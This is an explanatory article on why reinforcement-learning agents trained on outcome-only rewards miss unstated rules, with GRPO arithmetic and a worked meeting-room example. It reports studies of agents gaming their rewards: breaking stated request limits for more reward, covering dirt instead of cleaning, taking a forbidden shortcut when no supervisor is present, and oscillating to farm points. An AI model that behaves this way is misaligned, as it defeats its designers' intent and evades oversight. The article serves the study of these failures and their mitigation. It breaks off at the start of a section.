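# Why reinforcement learning agents miss unstated rules and fall back on shortcuts

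## What an unstated rule is and how outcome-only training works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go, robots that handle objects, and language models that solve mathematics problems or operate software for a user. The score often depends only on the outcome, such as whether the program won the game or gave the correct answer. The people who build these systems usually also want the program to reach the result in an acceptable way, but they rarely write down everything they would count as acceptable. Programs that learn from results alone often break these unstated rules, for several reasons.

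The program that learns is the *agent*. It acts in an environment, such as a maze, a computer desktop or a conversation, and at each step it receives an observation and chooses an action. Its *policy* maps what it has observed to the probabilities of its next actions. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task. The *reward* is a number that the designers attach to what happened, and training adjusts the policy so that behaviour with high reward becomes more likely. Because the policy gives probabilities, the agent does not always act the same way in the same situation. This variation allows *exploration*, which means trying actions whose value the agent has not yet learned. Exploration is the agent's only way of finding out that something else would have earned more reward. For a language model, the observation is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one),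 and an episode is a whole answer or a whole session of commands and replies.

An *outcome-only reward* depends on the final result of an episode and not on the steps that led to it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a well-known case in which the company trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on problems with checkable answers. A *verifier*, the program or model that decides whether an answer earns reward, compared the model's final answer with the correct one. A second reward, for format, depended only on whether the model had put its reasoning and its answer between the proper tags. The developers placed no constraint on the reasoning itself. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The approach is appealing because it can produce results like this, checking an answer is easy, and nobody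 has to specify how to find it.

### One update, worked through

A reward of 0.7 may be a good result on a hard task or a poor one on an easy task, so a training method needs a baseline to compare it with. Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the agent's own, to predict the reward. The paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need a second network. Instead, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the average reward across those attempts is the baseline.

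One update runs as follows. The agent makes *G* attempts at a task and the verifier scores each of them. The training program then computes an *advantage* for every attempt, a measure of how much better it scored than the baseline:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally, it raises the probability of actions from attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of actions from attempts with a negative one. A cap on each change keeps a single batch from altering the policy too much. Under an outcome-only reward, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a careless step in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

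Suppose four attempts score 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5, each reward lies 0.5 away from it, and the standard deviation is therefore 0.5. The two successes get an advantage of +1 and the two failures −1. (Some implementations use a slightly different standard deviation. With the sample version in *ThinkPrior* (2026), a paper on choosing training problems, the values come out at about ±0.87, and the direction of the update is the same.)

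Now suppose all four attempts fail and score 0, 0, 0, 0. Every score's difference from the mean is 0, and so is the standard deviation, so the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows standard practice and sets the advantage to zero in this case. Other programs add a tiny constant to the denominator, which also makes the advantage zero. Either way, the reward does not change the policy, and the same is true when all four attempts succeed.

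| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this pattern in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. When rewards are 0 or 1 and *k* of the *G* attempts succeed, the update equals the average direction that favours the successes over the failures, multiplied by √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. This multiplier, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail.

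Unanimous groups are common. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* produces one with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*, so at a success rate of 5%, about 81% of groups of four contain no information. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a popular variant of GRPO that discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. This makes better use of each update, but the agent still learns nothing from a task at which it always fails.

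### Rules that nobody wrote down

An *unstated rule* is a requirement that the designer or the community holds the agent to but that appears in neither its instructions nor its observations. Such rules are hard to avoid. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of the field, observed that a designer whose objective covers only one specific task implicitly expresses indifference to the rest of the environment. In one mild example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer, which made it hard to read. Nobody had told the model to keep to one language, and a correct answer earned full reward in any mixture. For the successor model, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language and accepted a slight drop in performance.

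Agents also break written rules. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that arrange medical care for a simulated patient and must get permission for certain steps. In seven hard scenarios, 52 runs achieved every required outcome, but none passed the strict check, nearly always because the agent had not obtained a required permission. The rule was in a written playbook, and agents opened the relevant page in 76% of runs, so ignorance of an unwritten rule cannot explain most of these failures.

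Researchers need two scores to measure whether an agent keeps an unstated rule. The *observed reward* is the score that training uses. The *hidden reward*, which the agent never receives, is the designer's separate score of whether the intended behaviour occurred. This distinction goes back to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). When an agent learns to earn more reward without behaving more as intended, the usual sign is that the observed reward rises while the hidden reward stays flat or falls.

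An agent that doesn't follow the intended rule often uses a *shortcut*, a strategy that earns reward in training without following that rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word slightly more broadly, for any decision rule that does well on standard tests and fails under harder conditions. The agent may learn a shortcut during training, or the shortcut may be its *default behaviour*, which is what it does before training has taught it anything about the task. For instance, an agent in a maze may head for the nearest visible goal from the outset, and a language model starts with many habits it has already learned from text.

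Specification gaming is scoring well on the literal objective while missing its intent. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gave the usual definition in *Specification gaming*, with the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had earlier called the same thing "reward hacking", a term still widely used.

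### The meeting room

For example, a language model might work as an office assistant with access to the company's calendar and chat system. Someone asks it to book a room for six people on Thursday at two. At the end of the episode, a verifier checks the calendar and gives a reward of 1 if it shows a reservation for a large enough room at that hour, and 0 otherwise. Every room belongs to a team, and colleagues ask the room's owner before they take it. The designers expect the agent to ask too, but neither its instructions nor anything on its screen mentions this custom. The observed reward is the result of the calendar check. The hidden reward is 1 only if the agent got the room and the owner had agreed beforehand.

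After training, the agent books rooms reliably and never asks anyone. There are at least four ways this could have come about.

The reward may not depend on whether the agent asks the owner before booking a room. Suppose the agent makes four attempts: it asks and books a suitable room; it books a suitable room without asking; it asks and books a room that is too small; it books a room that is too small without asking. The scores are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. Training reinforces one attempt that includes asking and discourages the other, so the two effects cancel. In a real office, training would probably discourage asking, because owners sometimes refuse and a refusal can leave the agent with no room. Such a rule is *reward-neutral*, meaning that breaking it leaves the outcome reward unchanged or raises it. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes an agent that makes phone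 calls for a customer and scores higher when it ignores business hours. More practice will not teach the agent to follow a reward-neutral rule, because following it does not raise the score, so the designers have to change the reward.

Now suppose that owners cancel any booking made without asking them, and that the verifier reads the calendar only after they have had time to cancel. Asking now earns more reward, but an agent that habitually writes straight into the calendar will still not learn to ask, because its four attempts all end in a cancellation and score 0, 0, 0, 0. If it asks in one attempt out of a thousand, a group of four will contain such an attempt about once in 250 groups. A lone success gets a large advantage, +1.73, but the agent can't learn from one until it occurs. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, writes that reinforcement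 learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". Verma's search agent at first wrote only malformed queries, and its reward stayed flat. It began to learn after a short round of imitation training on a few hundred good examples, without any change to the reward function. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, likewise blame a failure of exploration when language models in small simulated worlds settled into a strategy that earned reward before they had found the safe one. The remedy in such cases is to get the missing behaviour into the agent's attempts, through demonstrations, hints or a great many more tries.

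An agent may also miss a rule because it can't remember the information the rule depends on. Suppose only some rooms have an owner in a given week, and a morning message lists them. By the time the agent reaches the booking page, the message is no longer visible, and rooms with and without owners look the same. If the agent books an owned room without asking, the owner cancels. If it asks about an unowned room, nobody replies and the time runs out. An agent that acts only on the current page must treat both rooms alike. Training pushes it towards asking on some tasks and towards booking at once on others, always at the same observation, and if there are equal numbers of each, the pushes cancel out. The reward is sound and the agent may well have tried both actions, but it lacks a record of the morning's message and the habit of consulting it. The remedy has to supply both, for example through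 a longer history or a network that carries information from step to step.

The last possibility is harder to spot, because training appears to have worked. Suppose that asking earns reward, the agent tries it, and every room has an owner, so the agent has nothing to remember. But in the training office, each room's owner happened to be the manager of the person who wanted it. The requester's manager was then a cue that predicted reward as well as the rule "ask the room's owner" did, so training could not favour the rule over the cue. In an office where rooms belong to other people, the agent will message the manager, book the room, and lose it. Raising the reward for asking would strengthen both habits together. The designers need training tasks in which the cue and the rule call for different actions, including some rooms that belong to somebody other than the requester's manager.

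All four histories can leave the same record, a booked room and an owner whom nobody asked, so the record alone is not enough to tell which one occurred. They can also occur together. Suppose the designers notice that the reward does not depend on asking and subtract 0.5 whenever the agent books without asking. If the agent never asks, four successful bookings now score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 instead of 1, 1, 1, 1. The scores are still identical, so the policy still does not change. Li and Shi's experiments are consistent with this. Penalizing violations did not reliably produce agents that both finished their tasks and kept the rule. That worked only after they also rewarded compliance and added a few scripted demonstrations of it, so that the agent encountered compliant behaviour early in training. But if every room in the demonstrations belongs to the requester's manager, the agent will learn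 to message the manager rather than the room's owner.

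## Rules that make no difference to the reward

In the meeting-room example, the verifier checks only the calendar, so two attempts that end with a suitable room receive the same advantage whether or not the agent asked the owner. If owners always agree and asking takes no time, the reward will not steadily raise the share of attempts in which the agent asks.

Now suppose that half the owners refuse, and that a refusal leaves the agent without a room. The agent makes four attempts. It asks twice, and one owner refuses while the other agrees. It books directly twice and gets the room both times. The rewards are 0, 1, 1, 1, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The refused attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get +0.58 each. On average, asking has an advantage of −0.58 and booking directly +0.58, so training makes the agent ask less often.

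The general case is just as simple. Let *q* be the share of attempts in which the agent asks, *s*(ask) and *s*(direct) the success rates with and without asking, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The group's mean reward is *q* × *s*(ask) + (1 − *q*) × *s*(direct). Subtracting this mean from *s*(ask) gives the average advantage of asking in a large group:

(1 − *q*) × (*s*(ask) − *s*(direct)) ÷ σ

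The sign of the average advantage depends only on whether asking or booking directly succeeds more often, so a small difference is enough to train the agent out of asking. If direct booking always works, one owner in fifty refuses, and the agent asks half the time, then asking has an average advantage of about −0.10, and over many updates the agent asks less and less. Training stops discouraging asking only when the agent no longer asks at all, because every attempt then succeeds and every advantage is zero.

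Training may change how often a model follows a rule even when following it makes no difference to the reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a dispute about GRPO's cap on each update. Some researchers argue that the cap has the side effect of amplifying responses the model already favours, even when the rewards are random. Others attribute the reported gains from random rewards to quirks of the algorithms and the evaluations. If the first group is right, a model that rarely asks questions could come to ask even fewer, even if asking makes no difference to the reward.

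Good experimental evidence shows that training makes an agent more likely to break a rule when doing so raises its reward. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, with GRPO on simulated work orders. In one kind of task, the agent had to complete computing jobs, either locally or through an external service, but was allowed only a limited number of external requests. The service accepted requests beyond the limit, which let the agent finish more work, and the reward accurately measured finished work. In 12.5% of attempts before training, the agent broke the limit and scored higher than any permitted strategy could. After training on the task reward alone, it did so in 70.8%.

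The instructions stated the limit, so the result shows that agents will learn to break a rule they have been told if doing so earns more. This happened even in a run where only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded breaking the limit and the rest permitted the extra requests. After 128 updates, the agent in that run was still making profitable violations in 97.9% of restricted attempts.

### A separate score for the path

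Li and Shi studied rules that an agent can break without affecting whether it completes its task. They built system-administration and customer-service tasks with three such rules: check a precondition before acting, do not repeat a request that someone has just refused, and read something before changing it. Agents trained only on the outcome learned to solve new tasks of the same kind but broke the rules in nearly every episode.

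Li and Shi then added a second score. A program examines each action together with the state just before it. If the action breaks a rule, the program attaches a penalty to the tokens of that action. If the action fulfils an obligation, such as making a required check, the program attaches a credit. The outcome reward stays in place. The full method, which also includes a few scripted examples of compliance and a gradual withdrawal of the second score, brought violations close to zero while success stayed high. It worked for models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the agents took about as many actions as before. (The paper gives the number of training runs as three in one place and five in another.)

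The case for a second score rests on the variance of the rewards within a group. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so when it is zero the reward does not change the policy. Let *O* be the outcome reward, Φ the score for following the rules, and β the weight on that score. The total reward is *R* = *O* + βΦ, and its variance is

Var(*R*) = Var(*O*) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(*O*, Φ)

Var(*O*) measures how much the outcomes differ. Even a large Var(*O*) does not help with a reward-neutral rule, because differences in outcomes give the agent no reason to keep the rule.

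β²Var(Φ) measures how much the attempts differ in following the rules, and it can remain when the outcomes are identical. Suppose all four attempts get a room and the agent asked in two of them. Give asking a credit of 0.5. Var(*O*) is 0, but β²Var(Φ) is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The rewards become 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1 and the advantages +1, +1, −1, −1. If the agent never asks, however, Φ is the same in every attempt and this term disappears too.

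The term 2βCov(*O*, Φ) is positive if attempts that follow the rule succeed more often than those that don't, negative if they succeed less often, and zero if they succeed equally often. In the group where one owner refused, the outcomes were 0, 1, 1, 1 and the agent asked in the first two attempts, so the covariance is −0.125. With β = 0.5, the total variance is 0.1875 + 0.0625 − 0.125 = 0.125.

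A positive variance means that the reward will change the policy, but it does not give the direction. In this last group, a credit of 0.5 only balances the loss from refusals, and a larger credit is necessary to make asking more common:

| Attempt | Outcome | Advantage, outcome only | Advantage, credit of 0.5 | Advantage, credit of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, owner refuses | 0 | −1.73 | −1.41 | −0.91 |
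| Asks, owner agrees | 1 | +0.58 | +1.41 | +1.69 |
| Books directly | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.39 |
| Books directly | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.39 |
| Average when asking | 0.5 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.39 |

Subtracting 0.8 for booking directly would produce the same advantages as adding 0.8 for asking, because only the differences within the group matter. Shen gives the corresponding condition for a penalty, which must exceed the difference between the best reward available by breaking the rule and the best available by following it. Li and Shi normalize the two scores separately before combining them, so that large differences in outcome do not outweigh the rarer penalties.

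They also tested the method on TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent types real commands into an isolated computer system. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory tree or a database. A model with 4 billion parameters committed 3.71 violations per episode with the outcome reward alone and 0.66 with the penalty added. It also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of about 4, so it had not become safer by doing less. The success rates were 12.2% and 9.7%, a difference well within the variation between the five runs.

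This is strong evidence that the penalty can change how an agent works. But the agents failed at about nine tasks in ten, so it's unclear how well the rule would hold in a capable agent that could often finish a task sooner by breaking it. Li and Shi acknowledge this limit. Li works for Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls for customers, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that such agents can learn to behave acceptably. None of the experiments used live calls. Li and Shi directed the work by voice, and a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper.

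### The inaction trap

An agent that does nothing never commits a violation. If the office assistant receives a penalty for booking without asking and no reward for getting a room, it can get the highest possible score, zero, by asking first or by ignoring the request, and ignoring it is easier. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*.

Li and Shi demonstrated this with a model that proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. The model received a penalty for each faulty step and no reward for finishing. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs. When they added a credit for progress to this penalty, two of the three runs still collapsed, while the third reached a 100% success rate.

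The danger is greatest early in training, when the agent fails at everything. Suppose four attempts all fail, with three, two, one and zero violations, and the last has none because the agent gave up at once. At a penalty of 0.1 per violation, the scores are −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. GRPO therefore reinforces giving up the most. A smaller penalty would not help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. At 0.001 per violation, the advantages would be the same. *EFRame* (2025) describes this problem for other secondary rewards. When every answer in a group is wrong, a reward for brevity can give a short wrong answer a positive advantage.

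Keeping the outcome reward usually gives the agent a reason to act, but this can fail if the rules fit the task badly. On simulated airline customer service, Li and Shi tried general rules such as confirming before making a change. The agent soon stopped making risky changes, even those the customer needed. Rules drawn from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, prevented this. They did not raise the average reward above that of outcome-only training, because the agent still struggled to work out which permitted change the customer wanted.

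A credit for compliance has a different weakness, because the agent can't earn it without first trying the compliant action. Li and Shi isolated this problem in a task where the agent could change a protected file only after reading an access list and requesting permission. If the agent skipped either step, the system reported success but left the file unchanged. The untrained model never read the list, even with the rule in its instructions, and no training method based on reward alone ever got it to succeed. Once the training included a single demonstration, the model learned to solve new versions of the task perfectly.

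Shen, by contrast, reduced profitable violations without demonstrations by subtracting 1 from the reward of any attempt that broke a rule. On the computing task, they fell from 12.5% of attempts before training to none of 48 afterwards, although 8.3% of those 48 still contained some violation. The penalty probably worked because the untrained model already finished the task within the limit in 72.9% of attempts, so training had plenty of compliant behaviour to reinforce. When the trained agent had permission to make more requests to the external service, it used them and completed almost as much work as the agent trained without a penalty, so it had not simply learned to avoid the service.

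### Someone has to write the rule

Both methods need someone to write a program that recognizes violations. Li and Shi identified their penalties by hand from knowledge of each domain. The rule may still be missing from the agent's instructions and observations, but the designers have put it into the reward, so it is no longer reward-neutral. The agent learns a rule that its designers already knew well enough to check, which is different from discovering a custom that nobody had thought to specify.

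The agent also learns only as much of the rule as the checker tests. In the meeting-room example, a checker might test whether the agent messaged the owner before booking. An agent could pass this test by sending the message and then booking the room without waiting for an answer. The observed reward would be perfect, but the hidden reward would be zero whenever the owner had not agreed.

In one attempt to reduce the manual work, Li and Shi replaced their specific rules for a set of file-handling tasks with three general ones, based on whether each tool reads, changes, checks or submits something. The agent learned almost as efficiently as before. General rules like these are useful for a principle such as "read a file before overwriting it", but the agent could not learn from a label on the booking tool that colleagues expect to be asked about their rooms.

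The model also judged its own attempts. In a customer-service experiment, this judge caught every violation that the rule program caught, but wrongly flagged about 6% of acceptable actions. Agents trained with this judge committed about 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task. Agents trained with the written rule averaged 0.38 violations and a success rate of 33%. The comparison favours the written rule, but less decisively than the averages suggest, because there were only three runs. A mean success rate of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47 is what one perfect run and two complete failures would produce.

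### Constraints in a cleaning gridworld

A penalty has to be large enough to deter the agent in every situation where it might break the rule. A penalty of 0.8 is enough if booking a room without asking gains the agent 0.5 on an ordinary day, but not if the room is for a board meeting and the reward for getting it is 5. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, make this point with a mathematical model of agents that choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. If the agent gives the task and the rule fixed weights, a sufficiently valuable task outweighs the rule, even where people never approve of breaking it. An absolute prohibition avoids this, but it can be harmful if the designers have chosen the wrong rule.

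*Constrained reinforcement learning* treats the rule as a limit instead of another term in the reward. The designers score violations separately, and the agent maximizes its reward while keeping the violation score below a chosen level. In practice, many methods multiply this score by a number and subtract the result from the reward, raising the number when the agent exceeds the limit. If the number stays fixed, the method is an ordinary penalty.

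*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) applied the fixed version to a simulated cleaning robot. The robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It can pick up dirt and carry it to a bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The observed reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts cells that do not look dirty, so a covered cell counts as clean. The hidden reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

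Osei first confirmed that the sensor gave almost the same reward for the intended behaviour as for the shortcut. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written program that covered all the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing. A program that took the dirt to the bin scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 pieces on average, but it took more steps.

The learning agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action. It had the same problem even though it does not compare groups of attempts as GRPO does. After 500 episodes of training on the sensor's score, it covered two pieces of dirt, delivered none and scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor.

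For the second agent, Osei subtracted 2 from the training reward each time it covered dirt and 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. Covering a cell raised the sensor's score by only 1, so it now lowered the reward overall. The trained agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, again with a reported sensor score of 23.

The cost has an exact relation to the two rewards. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's count ends up under a rug, in the bin or in the robot's possession. If it reaches the bin, it adds 1 to the hidden reward. Otherwise, it adds 1 to the cost. Over an episode, therefore:

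gain in sensor score = hidden reward + cost

If a program stopped the episode before the cost could exceed some limit *K*, the hidden reward could never fall more than *K* below the gain in the sensor's score. Osei proves this but did not train an agent under such a limit. The guarantee would not prevent inaction, because a robot that never moves satisfies it with zero cost, zero hidden reward and zero gain in the sensor's score. It also depends on the designer having listed every way to improve the sensor's reading without cleaning, which is possible in a grid with six actions but much harder in an office.

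The improvement was measured on one layout, with one final episode for each agent, and some of the figures conflict. Osei writes that the second agent did not abandon any dirt, but it had a recorded cost of 1 without covering any, which means it ended the episode still carrying a piece. The sensor score reportedly rose by 2 for the first agent and 3 for the second, but they cannot both have started from the same layout and finished with a score of 23.

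The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the penalty from the effects of the other changes. The second agent trained for 300 more episodes and learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory. The agent's hidden reward then fell back towards the first agent's level, which suggests that the penalty would not have been enough without continued demonstrations.

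## Rules that would pay but are never tried

An agent can also fail to learn a rule that would earn it more reward, because training reinforces only what the agent does. In the meeting-room example, suppose that owners always agree when the agent asks for their room, but half of them notice when it books without asking and cancel the booking before the verifier checks the calendar. Asking first would then succeed every time, and booking directly would succeed half the time. But the untrained agent asks in only one attempt in a thousand, so training has few chances to reinforce asking.

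If each attempt keeps the rule with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts contains at least one that keeps it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*

With *p* = 0.001 and *G* = 4, this is about 0.4%, the one group in 250 mentioned earlier.

| Chance that one attempt keeps the rule | At least one in 4 attempts | At least one in 8 | At least one in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |
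| 0.01 | 3.9% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

Such small probabilities are common when following a rule takes several steps. If the agent must look up the owner, write a message and wait for the answer, and it does each of these one time in ten, it completes all three in one attempt in a thousand.

Training can also lower the odds that the agent ever tries asking. Suppose the agent at first books directly in about half its attempts and botches the booking form in the other half. A group might contain two direct bookings, one of which the owner cancels, and two botched forms. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, so a direct booking gets an average advantage of +0.58 and a botched form gets −0.58. Training therefore reinforces booking directly, which is better than botching the form but worse than asking.

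In the simplest kind of policy, each behaviour has a weight, and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If the weights are 1 for booking directly, 1 for botching the form and 0.002 for asking, the probability of asking is about 0.001. Suppose training then multiplies the weight for booking directly by 10 and divides the weight for botching the form by 10. The weight for asking stays the same because the agent never tried it, but its probability falls to 0.002 ÷ 10.102, or about 0.0002. The agent now asks in about one group in 1,260. (In a neural network the behaviours share parameters, so the numbers would differ.) Settling on a strategy that earns some reward before trying one that earns more is often called *lock-in*.

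### Vanishing gradients

Larger groups make it more likely that the agent asks at least once, but learning may still be very slow. Training follows a *gradient*, which describes how small changes to the model's parameters would change the average reward. Suppose, for simplicity, that asking earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The average reward is *p*, the probability of asking, and its slope with respect to the logarithm of the odds of asking is *p*(1 − *p*). The slope is 0.25 when the agent asks half the time and about 0.001 when it asks once in a thousand attempts. Even if training averaged over infinitely many attempts, the first steps would be about 250 times smaller for an agent that asks once in a thousand attempts than for one that asks half the time.

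Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general result of this kind. For any given task,

size of the gradient ≤ 6 × *L* × γ × σ^(2/3)

Here *L* is the length of the answer in tokens, γ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the answers the model might give. If nearly all of those answers earn the same reward, σ is close to zero and so is the gradient, even if that reward is poor. Razin and colleagues expect this when training has to reverse something the model already does, as with an agent that habitually books without asking. They also expect it when a task looks very different from the text the model first trained on.

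The theorem covers PPO, which predates GRPO, and direct maximization of the reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which in very large groups would reduce the handicap in the asking example from a factor of 250 to about 16. But a group of four usually contains no successful attempt for this division to amplify.

To test whether slow learning or poor exploration was to blame, Razin and colleagues trained small classifiers with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient over all of them. They first taught each network to spread its guesses over several labels per example, and then rewarded a single label. Reinforcement learning worked well when the rewarded label was one the network already guessed. When it was not, the network did not reach a high reward in any reasonable time, even though the gradient calculation included the correct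 answer at every step. Supervised training, which shows the network the right answer, succeeded quickly in both cases.

They found the same pattern in small language models. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about passages of text, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when supervised training came first. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly and adding a bonus for varied outputs all failed to improve on the 0.10. But supervised training on just 1% of the examples, for 40% of the usual steps, was enough for the model to end up with 96% of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase. The models, GPT-2 and T5, are tiny by current standards, but the result fits the experiments of Verma and of Li and Shi, in which a few demonstrations got training started.

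### Can training add new behaviour?

Because the starting probability matters, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model anything it could not already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It used pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For a single problem, the sampling formula gives this chance, with *k* in place of *G*.

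The trained models did better when *k* was small, for instance with a single attempt, but the original models did better when *k* was large. Suppose the original model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of its attempts, and training makes it solve 60 of them every time but removes its occasional successes on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the original model solves about 5 problems and the trained model solves 60. With 100 attempts per problem, the original model solves about 99 and the trained model still solves 60.

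The study also found that the original models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers, and concluded that the original model limits what this kind of training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers, could introduce new patterns. If this is right, an agent that almost never asks owners for permission is more likely to learn to ask from examples than from reward.

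*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position for training with a curriculum, which is a planned sequence of tasks. The starting probability limits what the agent can learn at first, but earlier tasks can change that probability, so the order of tasks could matter. If the agent first practises in an office where asking takes one click, it may later ask much more often in an office where it has to find the owner and write a message.

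The two positions are therefore closer than they look. A language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so saying an answer is "within" its range can only mean that it turns up in a feasible number of attempts. The 2025 result is good evidence that ordinary training tends to concentrate on answers the model already gives fairly often. It is weaker evidence for a permanent limit, and it concerns correct solutions to problems, not rules of conduct.

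### Gridworlds for language models

Çağatan and Zhao conducted the most direct study of lock-in and unstated rules, adapting *AI Safety Gridworlds* for language models. In the original tasks, by Leike and colleagues, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a small grid. It loses 1 point for most steps, and in several tasks it gains 50 points for reaching a goal, which ends the episode.

In *Absent Supervisor*, the agent can reach the goal in three steps by crossing a punishment tile or in nine steps by going around it. Crossing the tile reduces the observed reward by 30 points if a supervisor is present. This is the case in half the episodes, and the grid shows whether the supervisor is there. The hidden reward always includes the penalty, because the designers want the agent to behave the same way whether or not it is supervised.

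In *Boat Race*, the agent should sail clockwise around a track of eight cells, four of which have arrows. Entering an arrow cell in the right direction earns 3 points. The hidden reward measures progress around the track, so it stays near zero if the agent goes back and forth over one arrow.

Çağatan and Zhao gave the models each grid as text, along with the agent's symbol and the four permitted moves. They withheld the objective, the reward and the safety requirement, partly so that the models would not recognize a known test and imitate the safe answer. They first tested four large models without further training, running 100 episodes of up to 50 steps for each task.

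| Model | Absent Supervisor, observed | Absent Supervisor, hidden | Boat Race, observed | Boat Race, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 | 24.07 | 48.42 |

In Absent Supervisor, all four models tended to take the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, while GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two cells. In one episode, GPT-5-mini kept oscillating even after describing the oscillation in its reasoning.

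These results show the models' default behaviour. The prompts listed past observations and actions but no rewards, so the models had no score to pursue. Çağatan and Zhao therefore overstate the results when they describe them as specification gaming that emerges without training. A high hidden reward can also be accidental. In a task about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden reward because it wrongly treated the tile that shuts the agent down as an object to collect. When the tile disappeared from view, the model wrote that the tile "must have been picked up".

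Çağatan and Zhao also tested whether the models failed Boat Race because they hadn't been told the objective. The new prompt told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, as a rule card (a written statement of the true rules) would. The model's hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, and its observed reward from −19.94 to 6.82. Because Qwen3-235B-Thinking still did much better without being told the objective, Çağatan and Zhao conclude that missing instructions are not the main problem.

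The results support a different reading, at least for the model tested. The instruction raised its hidden reward by 31 points, closing more than half the gap to the other model's score. Before that, the model was mostly wandering, although the paper calls its behaviour a clear exploit. Exploiting the arrows efficiently would have earned about 25 points of observed reward, and the model lost almost 20. It evidently learned something useful from the instruction, and its remaining errors probably came from difficulty carrying out the task. More room for reasoning did not help by itself. With a limit of 16,000 tokens and no stated goal, the model's hidden reward was −10.2.

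### Training on the observed reward

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO with groups of four attempts.

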